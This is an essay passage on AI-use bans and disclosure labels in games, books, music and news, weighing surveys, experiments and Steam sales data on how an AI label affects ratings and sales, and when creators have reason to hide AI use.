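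A ban can fail even if it catches people who break it. If its checks lead to more false accusations than correct ones, or take more of the volunteers' time than AI submissions did, the venue would be better off with another rule. The ban also fails if honest contributors get tired of proving their innocence and leave, while the share of AI work stays the same.

How much rule-breaking is too much depends on what the ban is for. ICML's ban made almost no difference to papers' scores or to which papers the conference accepted, so it would be hard to defend as a way to change those decisions. But it did lead people to write more of the reviews themselves, which matters to authors who want a person's judgement. The amount of checking needed also varies. An encyclopedia's editors have to watch thousands of edits a day, while a prize's organizers only have to check a handful of finalists thoroughly,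 so they could keep AI out of the winners even if half of the entrants broke the rule.

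## Whether audiences care and what a label costs

In the summer of 2026 the research firm GameDiscoverCo surveyed about 3,800 Steam users on buying games with "any kind of 'we used AI' disclosure". According to Gamereactor, 43% didn't mind (23.4% had absolutely no problem with it and 19.6% were fine with it), 25.6% were neutral, and 31% had a problem with it (23.3% weren't keen and 8% said they wouldn't buy such a game).

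The firm found these respondents through giveaways and considers them more committed than most players, according to GameDiscoverCo's newsletter. Of the roughly 2,100 who gave usable answers, 51% accepted some uses of AI but not others. Coding was the use most often named as acceptable, with about 239 mentions, compared with 119 for prototypes and placeholders. Yet most respondents also wanted studios to disclose the use of coding agents, so some players probably want to know about a use they don't mind.

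Quantic Foundry, which studies what motivates gamers, found much more hostility in another poll. It surveyed 1,799 gamers between October and December 2025. GamesMarket reported that 85% had a negative attitude to generative AI in games, and 63% chose the most negative answer available. The questions were optional and came after a personality-style quiz, and people with strong opinions are more likely to answer them. The two firms also asked about different things, and a player who dislikes generative AI in games may still buy a game that uses it.

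Opinion on AI in news is less favourable than GameDiscoverCo's result. The Reuters Institute at Oxford University surveyed about 12,000 people in six countries in 2025. Only 12% were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, compared with 43% for news made mostly by people with some help from AI, and 62% for news made entirely by people.

### The same work with a different label

Sweeney thinks Steam's label ruins the chances of games that players would otherwise enjoy. Many opponents of AI think players reject labeled games because AI makes them worse. Both would expect those games to sell badly, so poor sales can't show who is right. Researchers can test the effect of the label itself by showing everyone the same work and changing only what they say about who made it.

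In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans ran 16 experiments with 27,491 people to test whether readers rate creative writing lower when they believe AI was involved. Most of the poems and stories came from ChatGPT, but the researchers told some readers that a person had written them. Readers who believed that AI was involved gave ratings 6.2% lower on average, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. A story that would have scored 5 out of 7 would get about 4.7.

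The penalty was small but very hard to remove. In *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, Dolan (2026) reports that the researchers tried praising the AI's abilities and giving it a name and a gender, but this did not reliably help. Readers were just as harsh when they heard that a person had used AI as a tool, so a more detailed label may not protect AI-assisted work. However, using AI to help write a story affects the part readers care about most, and players might be less bothered by a label about AI-written code in a game. The data end in June 2024, and attitudes may have changed since.

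A smaller experiment found no reliable effect, but its estimate is close to the larger study's. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 254 Americans one of two very short stories by the chatbot Claude. The average score out of 7 was 4.72 when the story carried a human name, 4.52 when it carried Claude's, and 4.37 with no author line. Scores were therefore about 4% lower under Claude's name than under a human one. With only about 80 readers in each of those two groups, the true effect could be anything from roughly 14% lower to 5% higher.

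The label did change how much work readers imagined. They typically estimated that the supposed human had spent 148 minutes writing the story and that Claude had spent 6, and readers who guessed a longer time tended to enjoy the story more. The researchers excluded another 43 people who could not remember the supposed author, although they had just seen the name. Steam's notice is at the bottom of a long page, so many shoppers presumably miss it.

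Music gives a similar result. Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025), in *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, played AI-generated excerpts to 178 people. Those who believed the music was by AI gave it an average liking rating of 2.87 out of 5, about 9% below the 3.15 from those who believed it came from film soundtracks. A third group, who were told that some pieces were by people and some by AI and had to guess which, gave an average of 2.89. The groups were small, and the "film soundtrack" description may have raised ratings, but the third group's result suggests that suspicion can lower ratings nearly as much as a label. If so, removing AI labels from a game store wouldn't remove this effect once players knew that many games used AI.

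*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites an experiment in which 565 people rated identical paintings as less likeable, beautiful, novel and meaningful when they were labeled as AI. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that an AI label made a news article seem less accurate but had few wider effects.

People often like AI work when they don't know AI made it. In *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025), 34 listeners preferred an AI-generated calm track to a human one, and 32 of them thought a person had composed it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that people also tended to credit pictures they liked to human artists.

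These experiments support Sweeney's belief that a label can hurt work people would otherwise enjoy, but not his belief that this is unfair. Someone who values a song partly because a person wrote it learns something relevant from the label. Similarly, a perfect forgery of a Vermeer sells for far less than a real one, and few people think the buyers are irrational.

People can also rate a work lower without being willing to pay less for it. In an experiment published in 2025, Martin Abel and Reed Johnson had about 650 people read the start of a story by ChatGPT, and told only half of them that AI had written it. That half judged the story more harshly, but both halves gave up about the same amount of their pay to read the ending. Afterwards, nearly 40% of participants said they would have paid less for a story by AI. People's stated objections may therefore overstate how much an AI label affects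 their spending, at least for a short story they have already started.

### Why games with a notice do worse

Games with an AI notice get worse reviews on Steam. Bazzaz and Cooper (2026), in *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games*, collected 508,192 reviews and found that 68.4% of those for games with a notice recommended the game. The share was 86.3% for games with procedural generation, an older technique in which programmers write rules that build levels or landscapes automatically. The gap was 8 percentage points among paid games and 33 among free ones.

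Only 4.7% of the reviews of games with a notice mentioned AI, and about half of those still recommended the game. Excluding every review that mentioned AI would raise the recommendation rate only from 68.4% to 69.3%, so open objections explain less than one point of the 18-point gap. Some reviewers objected on principle. One called a game close to perfect but refused to recommend it because AI had made some of the background art. The rest of the gap could come from players who dislike generated art but don't mention it, or from games that are worse for other reasons.

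For *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam*, Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic (2026) searched negative reviews for words such as "generative", "stolen" and "lazy". The words appeared in about 22% of negative reviews of games with an AI notice and 17% of those of other games. That difference could be chance, and players evidently use words like "lazy" about games whether or not they involve AI.

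The best evidence for Sweeney's view is a sales study by the data firm Game Oracle. Burton (2025), in *AI in Games*, compared 9,879 paid games released between January and October 2025, using first-month review counts as a rough measure of sales. PC Gamer's *Data analyst finds 'AI stigma' on Steam* reported that games with an AI notice had about 53% fewer reviews after he allowed for publisher, genre and the developer's experience. The gap was wider for accomplished developers, while AI made no difference to low-quality games. Notebookcheck's *Study suggests AI is hurting video game sales* reported that, among games with at least 100 reviews, the typical rating was 84.6% with a notice and 88.3% without.

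A difference in quality or budget could produce the same gap even if nobody read the notices. Suppose polished games get 100 reviews on average and rushed ones get 20. If 80% of games with a notice are rushed, but only 30% of the others, games with a notice average 36 reviews and the others average 76. That is 53% fewer reviews for games with a notice, even though the notice had no effect. A studio that can't afford an artist probably can't afford much testing or advertising either, and Game Oracle acknowledges that it couldn't fully measure such differences.

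My example requires a large difference in quality, so some of the 53% gap may well be due to the label. Game Oracle calculated that a hidden factor could explain the penalty if it nearly tripled the odds of using AI and cut reviews by 22%. Such a factor couldn't explain the whole gap, because it would produce a difference of at most 22%, even if every AI game had it and no other game did. *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (2026) found a gap of 11.9 points in ratings but warns against blaming either the label or the quality of AI games, because its comparison games were a favourable selection.

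A study that followed the same games before and after they got a notice would be more convincing. Haro found many successful games that added theirs after release, so such a study is possible. It would have to leave out games that added the notice during a scandal, since the bad publicity could reduce sales by itself.

Many games fail completely, with or without an AI notice. In Game Oracle's sample, 19.8% of games with a notice got no reviews in their first month, compared with 15.2% of games without one. This roughly fits GamesRadar+'s reading of Haro's census, that games with AI are as likely to fail as games without it, though fewer of them reach modest success. Games with a notice can still be hits. GamesRadar+ reported an estimate that they earned $660 million in 2025, and that 12 of them had each made at least $10 million.

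### When silence pays

In July 2026 the solo developer of *Bahast*, an action role-playing game, wrote on Steam that finishing the game in a reasonable time without AI was nearly impossible. The developer offered to use less AI if the game made enough money. GamesRadar+'s *Devs don't buy Steam disclosure claiming gen AI was a necessity* reports that other developers, some of whom also work alone, responded with scorn. The developer would probably have attracted less attention with a vague notice, and even less with no notice at all.

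*Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed AI use were trusted less, even when they had to disclose it. It also cites a study in which people reacted better to a generated news picture when the publisher said using AI protected someone's privacy than when the publisher said it saved money. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) notes that people may engage less with labelled social media posts, which gives creators a reason not to disclose AI use.

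Burton assumed that developers are honest, because breaking Valve's rule would be riskier than following it. Whether it is riskier depends on three numbers. If a label costs a share *L* of sales, exposure would cost a share *C*, and the chance of exposure is *q*, disclosure pays when

*L* < *q* × *C*.

Suppose a studio expects $100,000 in sales and would lose 60% of them if players discovered undisclosed AI art. If the label costs 6% of sales, the studio loses $6,000 by disclosing, so disclosure pays if the chance of exposure is above 10%. If the label costs 53%, as a literal reading of Game Oracle's result would suggest, disclosure pays only if the chance is above 88%. Neither percentage is a measured effect of Steam's label on sales, but the example shows that a costly label can make disclosure unprofitable even when exposure is likely.

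The chance of exposure also depends on what the AI made. Players soon notice a character with six fingers but may never spot a generated brick texture, so studios have more reason to disclose AI art when it is easy to recognise.

Buyers learn less from a missing label when some studios don't disclose their use of AI. The table shows this for 1,000 new games, counting only uses of AI that the store's rule covers.

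| Games that use AI | Of these, undisclosed | Games without a label | Share of unlabelled games that are free of such AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0 | 400 | 100% |
| 600 | 200 | 600 | 67% |
| 900 | 300 | 400 | 25% |

In the last two rows, the same share of studios, one in three, hide their AI use. A missing label becomes a much less reliable sign that no AI was used only because more studios use it. Buyers may not realise this. In one experiment cited by *Unspectacular Feed*, labels on generated images made people more willing to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images.

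Harsher penalties would discourage creators from hiding their use of AI, but in the mathematical model in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026), they also reduce the value a platform gets from good AI work. The platform therefore does best with a moderate penalty, and sometimes with none. A buyer who wants no AI work at all would choose a higher penalty than that platform. Disclosure rules may also change how some creators work. *The Indirect Disclosure Effect* reports that creators who expect to disclose their use of AI fear that audiences won't recognise their own part in the work, and adjust how they use it.

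### Certifying human work

If readers don't trust that a book without an AI label was written by a person, the missing label does little for an author who writes every word herself. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, introduced its Human Authored mark in January 2025 to give such authors a way to show that they wrote their books. A person must have written the text of a certified book, but the author can still use AI for minor help such as checking spelling or doing research. For example, a novelist can ask a chatbot how a telephone exchange worked in 1925, as long as she writes the scene herself.

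The Guild relies mainly on authors' word. An author registers a title, declares that a person wrote it and signs a licence to use the logo, and readers can look the book up in a public database. The logo is a trademark, so the Guild can take legal action against anyone who misuses it. This may deter some liars, but it doesn't help the Guild find them. Other schemes are looser, such as the "Not By AI" badge, which creators can use if they estimate that people made at least 90% of their work.

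Certified books are a tiny part of the market. The Guild has more than 15,000 members, and if each of them certified five books, the total would be about 75,000. American authors self-published more than two million titles in 2023. A reader can therefore conclude almost nothing from the absence of the mark.

It isn't clear yet how much the mark helps a book. In Todasco and Cesare's experiment, the story scored 0.35 points higher with a human name than with no author line, but the difference could be due to chance. Readers who already assume that a person wrote a good book learn nothing new from the mark. They may value it more if AI-written books become so common that they stop making that assumption.

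The mark could survive in a market where nearly everything else is made with some AI, because it doesn't promise that the author avoided AI completely. Similarly, American rules allow a product to be labeled "organic" if at least 95% of its ingredients, not counting salt and water, are organic. A comparable mark for a whole video game would be much harder to justify, since few studios know who or what wrote all the code libraries they use. A studio could still certify a game's art or voices.

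False claims are a bigger threat to a "human-written" mark than grammar checkers are. Suppose people wrote 100 of every 1,000 books, all 100 carry the mark, and 2% of the other 900 carry it falsely. About 85% of the marks are then true. If people wrote only 10 of the 1,000, at the same rate of cheating, only about a third of the marks would be true. So readers would have the most reason to doubt the mark when human-written books are rare, which is also when it would help honest authors most.

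Inspections could reduce the cheating, as they do for organic farms. An inspector could read an author's drafts and question her about them, but somebody would have to pay for it. If the author paid and the fee were $300, it would be a trivial expense for a bestselling novelist but would take 30% of the book income of an author who sells 500 copies and earns $2 on each.
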